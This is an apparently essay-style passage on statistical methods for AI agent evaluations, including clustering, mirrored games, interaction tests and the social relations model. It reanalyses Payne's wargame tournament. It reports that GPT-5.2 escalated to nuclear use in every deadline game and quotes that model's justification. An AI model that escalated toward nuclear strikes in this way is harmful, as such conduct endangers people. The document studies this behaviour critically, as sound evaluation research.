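The first factor, σ²/*km*, is the variance for *km* independent observations. The second, 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, is the *design effect*, and dividing the number of observations by it gives the *effective sample size*.

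Payne's games averaged about 16 turns. If *r* is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 15 × 0.3 = 5.5, so 329 turns carry about as much information as 60 independent ones, and the true standard error is 2.3 times the naive one. Longer games would add little, because the effective sample size approaches *k*/*r* as *m* grows, which is 70 for 21 games.

The value of 0.3 is only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on it. The 329 turns are equivalent to about 132 independent turns if *r* is 0.1, and 39 if *r* is 0.5.

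Correlation between turns in the same game affects Payne's evidence on disposition. Claude's actions came close to its signals 72% of the time and Gemini's 50%. If each model made 224 independent decisions (14 appearances of 16 turns each), the 22-point gap would have a standard error of 4.5 points and a p-value of about one in a million. With *r* at 0.3, the standard error is 10.5 points and the p-value is about 0.04. Above an *r* of roughly 0.35, the gap is not significant at the 5% level. This calculation is rough because it ignores that the two models played each other in six of the games. I think the gap is probably real, but we can't judge the strength of the evidence from turn counts alone. Anyone could estimate *r* from the game records that Payne posted online.

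The design effect formula also assumes games of equal length. When lengths differ, *m* should be the sum of the squared lengths divided by the sum of the lengths. GPT-5.2's game against itself lasted 40 turns and Claude's lasted 7, so *m* for the two is 35, not their average length of 23.5. Because Payne's games varied in length, an *r* of 0.3 would mean a design effect above 5.5.

### Games that share a scenario

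Whole games also cluster by scenario. Payne's 21 games used seven scenarios, and an agent that does well in one game about minerals will probably do well in another.

Suppose an agent's true win rate varies from scenario to scenario with a standard deviation of 20 points. Replaying one scenario without limit reveals the agent's exact win rate there, but that rate still has a standard error of 20 points as an estimate of the agent's average over all such scenarios. With seven scenarios, replays can reduce the standard error to 20/√7, or about 7.6 points, but no further. This uncertainty disappears only if the goal is to estimate the agent's average over those seven scenarios alone.

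*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) measured how strongly repeated attempts at the same task resemble each other, by giving AI agents the same questions up to 64 times each. On GAIA, a test that requires reasoning and tools, *r* ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 depending on the model and the difficulty. On FRAMES, which requires finding and combining facts from several documents, it ranged from 0.50 to 0.71. These values are a better guide to replays of one scenario than to consecutive turns, and they may not carry over to wargames, but they suggest that an *r* of 0.3 is not extreme.

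At an *r* of 0.30, 64 attempts at one question are worth about three independent observations. A higher *r* means that the agent is more consistent, which Mustahsan and colleagues consider desirable, but it also means that each repeated attempt adds less information.

One of the formulas their paper recommends divides by the total number of attempts, as if all were independent. If the result is meant to hold for new questions, the standard error from this formula would be too small. With 64 attempts per question, it would be too small by a factor of 4.5 at the lowest *r* they measured on GAIA and 7 at the highest. They give the correct variance formula later in the paper.

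### Clustered standard errors

The design effect requires a value for *r*. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a method from the social sciences that avoids this by working directly from the data. Subtract the overall average from every observation, and add up the differences within each cluster to get totals *D*₁, *D*₂, …, *D*ₖ. With *n* observations in all, the clustered standard error is

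√(*D*₁² + *D*₂² + … + *D*ₖ²) / *n*.

If the observations in a cluster tend to fall on the same side of the average, their differences from it add up to a large total. If the observations are unrelated, the differences partly cancel, and the formula gives about the same answer as the ordinary one. Miller describes the formula as a sliding scale between treating every observation as independent and treating each cluster as a single observation.

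The correction can be large. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found a clustered standard error 3.05 times the naive one. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, the ratio was 1.88, which corresponds to an *r* of about 0.28. On another reading test, with only three or four questions per passage, the ratio was 1.10.

Those tests have hundreds of clusters, but a small tournament may have seven, and the method is unreliable with so few. Suppose an agent plays six games in each of two scenarios and wins four in each. Its win rate in each scenario equals its overall average, so the differences from that average add up to zero within each scenario, and the clustered standard error is zero. Yet the agent has the same 8–4 record that gave Claude a Wilson interval of 39% to 86%. With a single cluster, the clustered standard error is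 always zero, because the differences from the average across all games always add up to zero.

Intervals can also be too narrow in less extreme cases. Even if the cluster averages follow a normal distribution exactly, a 95% interval that extends 1.96 clustered standard errors on either side of the estimate contains the true value only 88% of the time with seven equal clusters, and 75% with three. We can correct this ideal case by multiplying the standard error by √(*k*/(*k* − 1)) and replacing 1.96 with the matching value of Student's t-distribution, which is 2.45 for seven clusters, but this doesn't fix the 4–2, 4–2 example.

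Bowyer and colleagues tested the method by extending their simulation to clustered data. For each dataset they drew an overall success rate θ, then drew each cluster's own rate from Beta(*d*θ, *d*(1 − θ)). When *d* is small, the rates vary widely between clusters. In this model *r* equals 1/(1 + *d*), and their choice of *d* gives an average *r* of about 0.6, so the clustering was strong.

In the small datasets, clustered standard errors gave intervals that missed the true rate too often, as did the Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals, which don't account for clusters. Only a Bayesian model that included the clusters had the right coverage at every sample size.

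### Options when clusters are few

The simplest remedy is to reduce each game to one number and analyse those numbers. For Gemini's signals, that number is the share of turns on which its action matched its signal. Averaging the two copies' shares in the self-play game leaves 13 numbers, and an ordinary t-interval for their mean can be calculated without a value for *r*. The interval still doesn't account for any similarity between games from the same scenario.

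The choice between turns and games also changes what is being estimated. Counting turns gives a 40-turn game almost six times the weight of a 7-turn game, while averaging over games weights them equally. This matters in Payne's simulation because rapid escalation can end a game early by knockout, so counting turns gives the least weight to some of the most violent games. The researcher has to decide whether to measure how an agent behaves on a typical turn or in a typical crisis.

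Another option is to resample whole games. A computer draws 21 games at random from the original 21, allowing repeats, and keeps all the turns of each game it draws. It recalculates the result, repeats the process several thousand times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. This preserves the links between turns, which resampling individual turns would break. Miller similarly advises drawing entire clusters when estimating variance from part of a dataset.

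If the conclusion is meant to cover new scenarios, the bootstrap should resample scenarios instead. Seven scenarios allow only 1,716 different resamples, and three allow just ten. Bootstrap intervals were already too narrow in Bowyer and colleagues' small samples of independent results, and resampling whole scenarios leaves even fewer units to draw from.

A *hierarchical model* uses all the data and estimates the variation at each level. For an outcome recorded on every turn, it might set

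log-odds of the outcome = μ + scenario effect + game effect,

where μ is the agent's general tendency, and each set of effects follows a normal distribution centred on zero. The model estimates the spread of both distributions. If scenarios turn out to differ greatly, the interval for μ widens. For wins and losses there is only one result per game, so the data can't separate a game effect from chance, and only the scenario effect remains.

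Bowyer and colleagues' clustered model is a simple, one-level version. Their code draws 10,000 combinations of θ and *d* from the priors and weights each one by how probable it makes the observed successes in every cluster. It then resamples the combinations according to those weights and takes the middle 95% of the resampled θ values. The code is only a few lines of Python and runs in a fraction of a second.

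The weak point is the prior on how much the clusters differ, because seven scenarios contain little information about that. Bowyer and colleagues found that the model still performed well when they changed the true success rate, θ, but they kept drawing *d* from the distribution the model assumes, so their checks don't show what happens when that assumption is wrong. Researchers with only a handful of scenarios should report the interval under more than one prior for the spread between clusters. I would trust a hierarchical model most when its answer roughly agrees with the one-number-per-game analysis.

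### Variation between runs and between tasks

Many researchers measure uncertainty by running the whole evaluation several times and reporting how much the score changes. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, explains why this is incomplete. *Prediction noise* is the variation that comes from a model giving different answers to the same question. *Data noise* comes from having drawn one set of questions rather than another. The total variance is their sum:

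total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question.

Rerunning the same questions measures only the prediction noise. Wang gives the example of two models that never change their answers. On the same 100 true-or-false questions, one gets 50 right and the other 52. Every rerun will repeat those scores, but the number of questions a model gets right has a standard deviation of 5 across different sets of 100, so the lead of two is weak evidence that the second model is better. Wang faults the benchmark Terminal-Bench for basing its confidence intervals on prediction noise alone.

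Replaying the same scenarios in a tournament corresponds to rerunning the same questions. Dice rolls and accidents add to the variation between runs, and the variation due to the choice of scenarios corresponds to data noise.

Wang measured both kinds of noise across many question sets and more than 100,000 pairs of models. When two models answered the same questions, prediction noise in the difference between their scores was usually larger than data noise. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half that from prediction noise. Averaging several answers to each question can therefore make a comparison considerably more precise. This evidence comes only from tests with right and wrong answers, and Wang did not correct for clusters of related questions. It is not known whether prediction noise is also usually larger in strategic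 games, and the best way to divide a budget between scenarios and repeats depends on this.

Miller advises against lowering a model's *temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words, to reduce the variation between runs. In one of his examples, a model's chances of answering different true-or-false questions correctly are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. At temperature zero, every chance above 50% becomes 100% and every chance below it becomes 0%, which triples the variance between questions. Wang observed a similar shift on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, where data noise dominated at a low temperature and prediction noise at a higher one, while the total stayed about the same. Setting two agents to temperature zero would also make them different agents from the ones people use. They might replay a nearly identical game every time, which would make the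 result look precise while leaving it just as dependent on the choice of scenario.

### Turning dependence into precision

When two models answer the same questions, both tend to do well on the easy ones and badly on the hard ones. Subtracting one score from the other on each question removes this shared variation. In terms of variance,

Var(*A* − *B*) = Var(*A*) + Var(*B*) − 2 Cov(*A*, *B*),

so a positive covariance makes the difference more precise. In an example of Miller's with a correlation of 0.5, pairing cuts the variance by a third at no cost. If the questions also come in clusters, the clustered formula applies to the differences in place of the raw scores.

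Wang illustrates the gain with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If two models each solve about half of them, the difference between their scores must be 11 percentage points to be significant in an unpaired analysis and 8 points in a paired one. A paired analysis that also averages many answers to each problem lowers this to between 2 and 4 points.

The same approach works in a tournament when two agents face a common opponent in the same scenarios. Two agents that play each other can do the equivalent by playing every game twice with the seats swapped. Using the same seed both times gives a *mirrored* pair, in which each agent plays each seat once with the same luck. Bridge and poker players call this a duplicate deal.

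Suppose agents *A* and *B* play 20 mirrored pairs of a game in which the first player usually wins. In 14 pairs, the first player wins both games, so each agent wins once. In the other six, *A* wins both games. In total, *A* wins 26 of the 40 games, and the first player wins 34.

A sign test that treats the 40 games as independent gives a p-value of 0.08. A paired test discards the 14 split pairs, as it would draws, because they favour neither agent. *A* won all six remaining pairs, which gives a p-value of 0.03. Treating each pair as one observation also lowers the standard error of *A*'s 65% win rate from 7.5 to 5.3 percentage points.

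Swapping seats increases precision because neither agent can move first more often by chance. Consider two equal agents that play 40 games in which the first player wins 85% of the time. If a coin toss decides who moves first in each game, each agent's number of wins has a standard deviation of 3.2. If the agents swap seats, it is 2.3, so 40 games with swapped seats are as precise as 78 with coin tosses. The design effect formula covers this case too, and gives 0.51 with *m* = 2 and *r* = −0.49. Clustering reduces precision when results within a cluster tend to be alike, but increases it when, as here, an agent that does well in one game tends to do badly in the other.

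Moving first can decide the result if the agents don't do it equally often. If *A* moved first in every game, it would win about 85% of them against an equal opponent.

A six-game series contains only three pairs, so the paired test can't give a p-value below 0.25, even if one agent wins every game. Mirrored games would be valuable in a crisis simulation like Payne's, where the two states are unequal by design, but a series would need at least six pairs, or 12 games, for the test to reach significance.

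### An audit of mirrored games

Game Arena uses mirroring on a large scale. For games where position can matter, its scheduler plays both seat orders with the same seed. If one of the two games is missing, the scheduler can still run it even after cutting the pair's quota. The need for mirroring varies between games. In Dark Hex, a board game with hidden moves, the first player won 61.6% of 2,424 games. In Four in a Row, perfect play guarantees the first player a win.

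The published confidence intervals come from resampling individual games, separately for each seat order. To check whether resampling a different unit would have changed them, Plomecka and colleagues calculated the intervals for their 39 models in five ways, each with 500 resamples. Widths are in Elo points, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. The last column shows how many of the 741 pairs of models each analysis distinguished.

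| Unit of resampling | Average width | Pairs told apart |
|---|---|---|
| Team games counted four times | 12.65 | 695 |
| Single game, by seat order | 13.82 | 691 |
| Single game, ignoring seat order | 14.60 | 691 |
| Mirrored pair | 13.82 | 693 |
| Mirrored pair and match number | 13.55 | 692 |

Resampling mirrored pairs left the average interval width unchanged, but intervals shrank to 0.883 of their former width in Bargaining and 0.900 in poker, equivalent to having 28% and 23% more games. This makes sense because luck in the value of the goods or in the cards matters a great deal in those two games. The seed controls much less in chess, where every game begins from the same position. Ignoring seat order made the intervals wider, probably because the resamples no longer balanced the seats, so positional advantage added noise.

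The narrowest intervals in the table are the least trustworthy. Two of the ten games are played between teams of two, and comparing every member of one team with every member of the other records the same result four times. The published ratings avoid this, but the live scheduler did count team games four times, so it classed orderings of the models as confident too early. In simulations, counting each game once reduced the share of confident orderings that were wrong from 1.68% to 0.26% in Word Association and from 0.43% to 0.03% in the Coin Game, but required about one and a half times as many games.

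None of the five versions resamples the ten kinds of game themselves, so the intervals describe only how well the models play those ten.

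## Does an agent behave differently under different conditions?

Payne bases a conclusion about deadlines on changes in win rates, with GPT-5.2 winning more often under a deadline and Claude less often. An interval for each record doesn't show whether the change is more than chance, so the change needs its own test.

An *interaction* is a difference between agents that itself differs between conditions. Suppose agents *A* and *B* each play some games with a deadline and some without, and let *p* be the chance that an agent launches a nuclear weapon during a game. On the probability scale, the interaction is a difference of differences:

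(*p*_A,deadline − *p*_A,open) − (*p*_B,deadline − *p*_B,open).

It is zero when the deadline moves both agents by the same number of percentage points. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* gives this definition for trials that test two treatments at once, together with another based on odds. The odds of an event are *p*/(1 − *p*). Dividing an agent's odds with a deadline by its odds without one gives its odds ratio, OR, and the interaction is then

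OR_A / OR_B,

which equals 1 when the deadline multiplies both agents' odds by the same factor.

The two scales can even give different answers about which agent changed more. Suppose a deadline raises *A*'s chance of a launch from 2% to 10% and *B*'s from 50% to 65%. *B* changed more in percentage points (15 against 8), but *A* changed more in odds (a factor of 5.4 against 1.9). Percentage points are the right scale for estimating how many extra launches the deadline causes. Odds are more useful for asking whether the deadline shifts two agents' underlying tendencies equally, because an agent that starts near 0% or 100% has little room to move in percentage points.

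If the agent and the deadline both affect the outcome, the deadline's effect must differ between agents on the additive scale, the multiplicative scale, or both, as *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* points out. Reporting "an interaction" therefore means little unless the scale is named. *Precise Answers to Vague Questions* calls interactions removable if they appear or disappear depending on the scale, and warns about yes-or-no outcomes and bounded scales in particular. On Payne's escalation ladder, it similarly matters whether changes are measured in rungs or points. Going from major conventional operations (80) to nuclear posturing (175) is four rungs and 95 points, while going from an expanded nuclear campaign (725) to all-out nuclear war (1,000) is three rungs and 275 points.

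*A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) discusses "crossover" interactions, in which the direction of the difference reverses. Such an interaction is present on every scale. Claude beat GPT-5.2 in all three of their open-ended games and lost all three with a deadline, which is a crossover if those results reflect the agents' true chances. Because one agent's wins in a series are the other's losses, testing whether Claude's win rate changed also tests whether the gap between the two agents changed.

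### Comparing two verdicts

A common shortcut is to test each condition separately and compare which results are significant, but this can suggest an effect that the data barely support. Suppose an agent beats a rival 9–1 without a deadline and 7–3 with one. The sign test gives p-values of 0.02 and 0.34, so a researcher might report that the deadline removed the agent's advantage. But the agent still won 70% of its deadline games, and a direct comparison of 9 in 10 with 7 in 10 gives a p-value of 0.58, which is hardly any evidence that the deadline had an effect.

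One result can be significant and another not without the difference between them being significant, as Gelman and Stern (2006) explain in *The Difference Between “Significant” and “Not Significant” is not Itself Statistically Significant*. Gelman gave an example in a 2005 blog post of nearly the same name. One experiment estimates an effect of 25 with a standard error of 10, and another estimates 10 with the same standard error. Only the first estimate is significant. The difference between them is 15, with a standard error of √(10² + 10²), or about 14, so it is not significant, and the two experiments may well have measured the same effect.

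Two results can fall well on either side of the 5% threshold without differing significantly from each other. *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (Gelman, 2019) shows that two identical experiments can easily produce p-values of 0.2 and 0.005. Those p-values correspond to estimates 1.28 and 2.81 standard errors from zero, and the difference between the estimates is only 1.1 times its own standard error.

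Professional researchers often make the mistake of testing two effects separately for significance instead of testing the difference between them. *Erroneous analyses of interactions in neuroscience* (2011) reviewed 513 articles from five leading journals and found that 79 made this mistake and 78 compared the effects correctly.

Testing each condition separately can also miss a difference between them. If an agent wins 5–0 in one condition and loses 0–5 in the other, each result has a p-value of 0.0625, so neither is significant at the 0.05 level. Comparing the two conditions directly gives a p-value of 0.008.

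### Shuffling the deadline labels

The direct comparisons above use Fisher's exact test, which can be pictured with cards. GPT-5.2 won 6 of its 12 games against other models. We can write each result on a card, shuffle the cards and deal four into an "open-ended" pile. If the deadline made no difference, Payne's four open-ended results are like one of these random piles.

There are C(12, 4) = 495 possible piles. Of these, C(6, 4) = 15 contain only losses, which is what happened. Another 15 contain only wins, which would have been equally strong evidence in the other direction. The two-sided p-value is 30/495, or 0.061.

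In general, if an agent wins *K* of *N* games and *n* of the games belong to the first condition, the chance that exactly *a* of the wins fall in that condition is

P(*a*) = C(*K*, *a*) C(*N* − *K*, *n* − *a*) / C(*N*, *n*).

The two-sided p-value adds up P(*a*) for every outcome that is no more probable than the one observed.

For Claude, there are 924 ways to choose which six of its 12 games are open-ended. In 28 of them all six are wins, and in another 28 the open-ended games include all four of its losses, so the p-value is 56/924, also 0.061. The reversal between Claude and GPT-5.2 looks more dramatic but has a higher p-value. There are only 20 ways to choose three games from six, and two of them separate the wins from the losses completely, so the p-value is 0.10, the lowest possible with three games per condition.

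| Wins | Open-ended | Deadline | p-value for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, all rivals | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 0.061 |
| Claude, all rivals | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 0.061 |
| Gemini, all rivals | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 1.00 |
| Claude against GPT-5.2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0.10 |
| Claude against Gemini | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.2 against Gemini | 0 of 1 | 3 of 5 | 1.00 |

None of these changes is significant at the 5% level, although Fisher's test is conservative. With so few games, only a handful of p-values are possible, so the test's false positive rate is below the stated 5%. A Bayesian analysis looks far more favourable to Payne. With independent uniform priors for GPT-5.2's two win rates, there is a 99% probability that the rate with a deadline is higher. But those priors treat the two rates as unrelated, which implies an average difference of 33 percentage points between them before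 any games are played. A researcher who expected most changes of scenario to matter little would choose a prior in which the two rates are close together, and would be less sure that the rate with a deadline is higher.

#### Comparing like with like

GPT-5.2 also faced a different mix of opponents in the two conditions. Three of its four open-ended games were against Claude, compared with three of its eight deadline games. Suppose its true win rate were 30% against Claude and 60% against Gemini, with or without a deadline. We would then expect it to win 37.5% of its open-ended games and 49% of its deadline games, a rise of 11 points due entirely to the change in opponents.

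The *stratified* form of Fisher's test removes this problem by shuffling the labels only within each series. In GPT-5.2's series against Claude, the chance that all three open-ended games are losses is 1/20. Against Gemini, GPT-5.2 won three of six games, so the chance that the only open-ended game is a loss is 1/2. The chance of both is 1/40, and counting the opposite extreme doubles it to 0.05.

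That p-value is exactly at the conventional threshold, and it depends heavily on one game. If GPT-5.2 had won its only open-ended game against Gemini, the stratified p-value would have been 0.23. Stratifying is the better analysis here because the opponents were unevenly distributed, but a researcher should choose it before seeing which analysis gives the lower p-value.

### Six games counted twice

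GPT-5.2's rise and Claude's fall are largely the same finding. Three of GPT-5.2's four open-ended losses are Claude's wins, and three of its six deadline wins are Claude's losses. The two p-values of 0.061 are therefore not independent, and multiplying them to get a combined p-value of 0.004 would be wrong.

Excluding the games between Claude and GPT-5.2 leaves very little evidence that deadlines change either agent's results. Against Gemini, Claude's record went from 3–0 to 2–1 and GPT-5.2's went from 0–1 to 3–2. Both changes have a p-value of 1, meaning that every possible arrangement of the results would have been at least as surprising. Stratifying Claude's games by opponent also gives a p-value of 0.05, again because its six games against GPT-5.2 supply almost all the evidence. The claim that deadlines change who wins therefore rests mainly on those six games.

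### GPT-5.2's behaviour changed more clearly

Payne's safety warning is about how far a model escalates, regardless of who wins. The evidence of a change is stronger for escalation. Payne reports that GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% (1 of 6) of its open-ended appearances and in all 8 of its deadline games. Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.003 for this difference.

GPT-5.2's game against itself supplied two of the six open-ended appearances. Without that game, the counts are 1 of 4 against 8 of 8, with a p-value of 0.018. This safer figure is still well below the 0.061 for GPT-5.2's win rate.

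Stratifying by opponent weakens the evidence that GPT-5.2 behaves differently across conditions. How much depends on its opponent in the one open-ended game where it crossed the nuclear threshold. The p-value is 0.033 if the opponent was Claude and 0.10 if it was Gemini, because GPT-5.2 played only one open-ended game against Gemini, which leaves little to compare. Payne's game records would show who the opponent was.

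Payne counts any score of 450 or higher as tactical use, but two of the rungs above that line, at 850 and 950, are threats rather than strikes. The accident rule can also push a threat scored at 350 over the line without the model choosing it. Crossing 450 is therefore a good sign of extreme escalation, but a less reliable sign that the model decided to fire a weapon.

Other measures show the same pattern. GPT-5.2's average action rose from 78 points without a deadline to 200 with one, while Claude's rose from 187 to 198 and Gemini's fell from 183 to 180. The interaction is the difference between the models' changes, which is 111 points between GPT-5.2 and Claude and 125 between GPT-5.2 and Gemini. Its size is uncertain because Payne gives no standard errors for these averages and turns from the same game are not independent. But its existence probably doesn't depend on the ladder's arbitrary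 scores. Claude's median peak stayed at about 850 in both conditions, while GPT-5.2's rose from 175 to 900. Any rescaling that keeps the rungs in order would still show GPT-5.2's median peak rising and Claude's staying about the same.

The evidence that GPT-5.2's behaviour changed is stronger than the evidence that its win rate changed, but weaker than the p-value of 0.003 suggests. Payne compared several behaviours across conditions, so the p-value also needs a separate correction for multiple comparisons.

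### Was it the deadline?

Even a tiny p-value would show only that the two groups of games differed, not that the deadline caused the difference. *Confounding* occurs when something else that affects the outcome varies along with the condition, as the scenario did in Payne's tournament. GPT-5.2 met both rivals in both conditions, so stratifying by opponent could separate the effect of the deadline from that of the opponent. Stratifying by scenario can't do the same for the scenario's effect, because each scenario comes with only one kind of time limit.

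Differences between the scenario prompts could seriously confound the comparison between games with and without deadlines. All three deadline scenarios have prompts that encourage nuclear use. In the first-strike scenario, the players read that success "requires decisive nuclear action". In the regime-survival scenario, they read about the nuclear taboo, but also that the leader must consider every option when the alternative is national annihilation. In the military standoff, State Alpha learns that it is weaker in conventional forces and has to rely on nuclear deterrence. The open-ended prompts are about alliances, prestige and rising powers, and contain no such encouragement. A model that simply followed the hints in its prompt would therefore have escalated more in the deadline games even if the deadlines themselves had no effect.

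Payne, who acknowledges this problem, replies that each model behaved consistently across scenarios, which suggests that the shifts were responses to the time framing and not to the peculiarities of any one story. (Payne's summary for general readers attributes the change to deadline pressure without mentioning the problem.)

The reply is somewhat persuasive. GPT-5.2 reached at least 450 in all four deadline scenarios, so one odd scenario can't explain the pattern. The race for minerals especially supports Payne's case, because its prompt has a deadline but doesn't mention nuclear weapons. GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold in both of its games there and won both. On the last turn of one, its stated reasoning was that there was "no future turn to recover" and that the alternative to nuclear use was certain defeat. A model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, but these refer directly to the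 deadline. Game length doesn't explain the result either. Open-ended games lasted 21.6 turns on average and deadline games 11.1, so the models had more opportunities to use nuclear weapons in the open-ended games, where GPT-5.2 mostly held back.

Despite this consistency, the difference could still have another cause that several deadline scenarios share, since three of the four have higher stakes and more talk of nuclear weapons. The consistency also adds fewer independent observations than it seems to, because each deadline applies to a whole scenario. The fairest card-shuffling exercise would therefore shuffle whole scenarios. There are 35 ways to choose which three of the seven are open-ended. If GPT-5.2 had crossed the threshold in every deadline scenario and never in an open-ended one, the p-value would have been 1/35, or 0.029. It did cross once without a deadline, so the evidence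 from comparing whole scenarios is weaker than that.

Payne also says that in some early rounds, where the first-strike scenario had no enforced deadline, GPT-5.2 tended to de-escalate even though the prompt told it to strike first. This could be the best evidence in the paper, because it compares the same story under different rules. But Payne doesn't tabulate these games separately, and his appendix lists only the deadline version of the scenario.

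### Crossing deadlines with scenarios

A *factorial* or *crossed* design would separate the effect of the deadline from the effects of the scenarios by running every scenario both with and without a deadline. Whatever is peculiar to a scenario then affects both conditions equally and cancels out when the researcher compares them.

*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) is a good example of how to study this question. Programmers give coding agents a file of standing instructions, and McMillan tested whether the file's layout affects how well an agent follows it. The test instruction was to begin every function with a particular comment. McMillan varied the file's length, the position of the instruction, the number of files, and whether another file contradicted the instruction. On the main codebase, each combination had 50 runs, ten for each of five programming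 tasks.

This balance mattered because compliance differed by 26.2 percentage points between two of the tasks, while none of the four features had a detectable effect. If McMillan had tried short files on one of those tasks and long files on the other, the difference between the tasks would have looked like a large effect of file length. Payne's deadline comparison has this weakness.

McMillan tested 24 conditions rather than all 120 combinations of four lengths, five positions, three file arrangements and two conflict settings. The 24 were chosen to estimate the effect of each feature and three of the interactions. McMillan also identifies confounds in the study. One newer model needed a newer version of the agent software, so McMillan describes its results without attributing the differences to the model. Another comparison changed three features at once, so it can't show which of them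 mattered.

Some of the null results are stronger evidence of no effect than others. For file length and conflicting instructions, the data were 10 to 20 times as probable if there was no effect as if there was one. For position and number of files, McMillan only failed to find a difference.

A second factorial study, *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues, 2026), varied urgency itself. It gave five older OpenAI models the same 164 programming problems under 27 kinds of prompt, which combined three output formats, three personas and three levels of urgency. The most urgent prompts described a production outage and threatened the model with losing its job. Every problem appeared under every kind of prompt, so differences between urgency levels can't be due to problem difficulty.

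The interaction is the gap between the score under a combined prompt and the score predicted by adding up the separate effects of its parts, so testing one part at a time cannot detect it. GPT-4o-mini scored 12.2 points below the prediction under one combination that included moderate urgency. The larger model in the same family showed a similar pattern, but the two GPT-4.1 models were resistant to it.

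The 12.2-point gap is uncertain because it combines five scores: the plain prompt, the three single changes and the full combination. A score of 80% on 164 problems has a standard error of about 3 points, so if the five scores were independent, the gap's standard error would be nearly 9 points. Using the same problems for every prompt should reduce that, but the significance test that Jadhav and colleagues describe compares only two prompts at a time, so it doesn't show by how much. They could calculate the gap separately for each problem and estimate its standard error from the spread of those 164 values. The gap is also the largest of the 40 they calculated, so it probably overstates the true one.

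It would be easy to run each of Payne's scenarios both with and without a deadline. The mineral permits could expire in 15 turns in one version and have no expiry date in the other, with the rest of the prompt unchanged. The alliance scenario could be given a deadline by adding a summit at which the allies make their decision. If each of the three pairs of models played both versions of all seven scenarios, then swapped sides and played them again, there would be 84 games, four times as many as Payne played. GPT-5.2 would play eight games in each scenario, four with a deadline and four without. If it crossed the nuclear threshold more often with the deadline in all seven scenarios, a sign test on the scenarios would give a p-value of 2/128, or 0.016, without treating games from the same scenario as independent. It would take more games to show that the deadline changed GPT-5.2's behavior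 more than Claude's, because an interaction is harder to detect than a simple difference.

The deadline's length is also worth varying. Even in Payne's open-ended games, the models knew that play would stop after 40 turns. His deadlines ranged from 12 to 20 turns, but each length was used in a different scenario. Running the same scenario with limits of 12, 20 and 40 turns would show whether GPT-5.2 escalates more when it has less time, as it should if time pressure is the cause.

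## How can an agent's tendencies be separated from its opponent's influence?

An opponent can change an agent's behaviour as much as a deadline can. Payne compares three games in the alliance scenario. When Claude faced Gemini, the most extreme action by either side was a threat to destroy cities (850 on the ladder), and the game lasted 16 turns. When GPT-5.2 faced Claude, the most extreme action was a nuclear strike on a military base (575), and the game lasted 19 turns. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played all 40 turns and went no further than announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons (125). Payne concludes that who is playing matters more than the balance of forces. But with only one game per pair, the differences could come from the individual models, from how they react to each other, or from chance.

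An escalation rate therefore describes how an agent behaves against particular opponents. In a round robin, each agent plays every other agent but not itself, so no two agents face the same set of opponents. If Claude provokes its opponents, this raises the rates of GPT-5.2 and Gemini but not its own.

One simple method is to compare opening moves. Both sides move at once in Payne's simulation, so an agent's first action can't be a reaction to its opponent's. But opening moves show little about how an agent behaves under pressure, and studying that requires a model of both players.

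### Actor, partner and relationship effects

The psychologists David Kenny and Lawrence La Voie described such a model in 1984 for people who interact in pairs. In their *social relations model*, how often agent *i* escalates against agent *j* is

*y*ᵢⱼ = μ + *a*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ + *g*ᵢⱼ + chance error,

where μ is the overall average. The *actor effect*, *a*ᵢ, is how much more than average *i* escalates, whoever the opponent is. The *partner effect*, *b*ⱼ, is how much more than average other agents escalate when they face *j*. The *relationship effect*, *g*ᵢⱼ, is whatever remains that is peculiar to *i*'s behaviour towards *j*. Disposition is the actor effect, but the partner effect matters for safety too, since an agent that rarely escalates may still provoke others.

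In this invented tournament between four agents, each number is the percentage of turns on which the row agent escalates against the column agent.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 44 | 54 | 46 | 48 |
| B | 68 | – | 58 | 42 | 56 |
| C | 42 | 22 | – | 32 | 32 |
| D | 34 | 6 | 32 | – | 24 |
| Average | 48 | 24 | 48 | 40 | 40 |

B looks more aggressive than A, with an average of 56% against 48%. But B had to play A, which provokes its opponents, while A played B, which seems to calm them. Write *R*ᵢ for an agent's row average, *C*ᵢ for its column average, *M* for the overall average and *n* for the number of agents. The estimate that corrects for the missing opponent is

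*a*ᵢ = (*n* − 1) / (*n*(*n* − 2)) × [(*n* − 1)*R*ᵢ + *C*ᵢ − *nM*].

For A this gives 3/8 × (144 + 48 − 160) = 12, and for B it gives 3/8 × (168 + 24 − 160) = 12. The two agents are equally aggressive, and the 8-point gap between their averages comes entirely from their opponents. Swapping *R*ᵢ and *C*ᵢ in the formula gives the partner effects, which are +12 for A and −12 for B.

The model predicts that B will escalate on 40 + 12 + 12 = 64% of turns against A. B actually escalated on 68%, and the extra 4 points are either a relationship effect or chance. Distinguishing the two requires repeated games between A and B.

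The formula divides by *n* − 2, so it cannot separate actor from partner effects with only two agents. With three agents, the table has six cells. Estimating the average, actor effects and partner effects uses five degrees of freedom, which leaves one for all the relationships. With four agents, the table has twelve cells, and five degrees of freedom are left for relationships. The standard analysis, which estimates how much each kind of effect varies, needs at least four agents, and many more for precise estimates.

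With three agents, a researcher cannot distinguish a special relationship between two of them from a trait of the third. Suppose Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.2 all escalate equally often, except that Claude and Gemini each escalate 12 points more when they face each other. The formula then gives Claude and Gemini actor effects of +4 and GPT-5.2 an actor effect of −8. GPT-5.2 appears more restrained, although it escalates exactly as often as the other two do when they aren't facing each other. The model fits the six cells perfectly, so the researcher would see no sign of the problem. The one remaining degree of freedom can reveal only a cycle, such as Claude being unusually aggressive towards Gemini, Gemini towards GPT-5.2, and GPT-5.2 towards Claude.

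### Yes-or-no behaviour in Payne's crises

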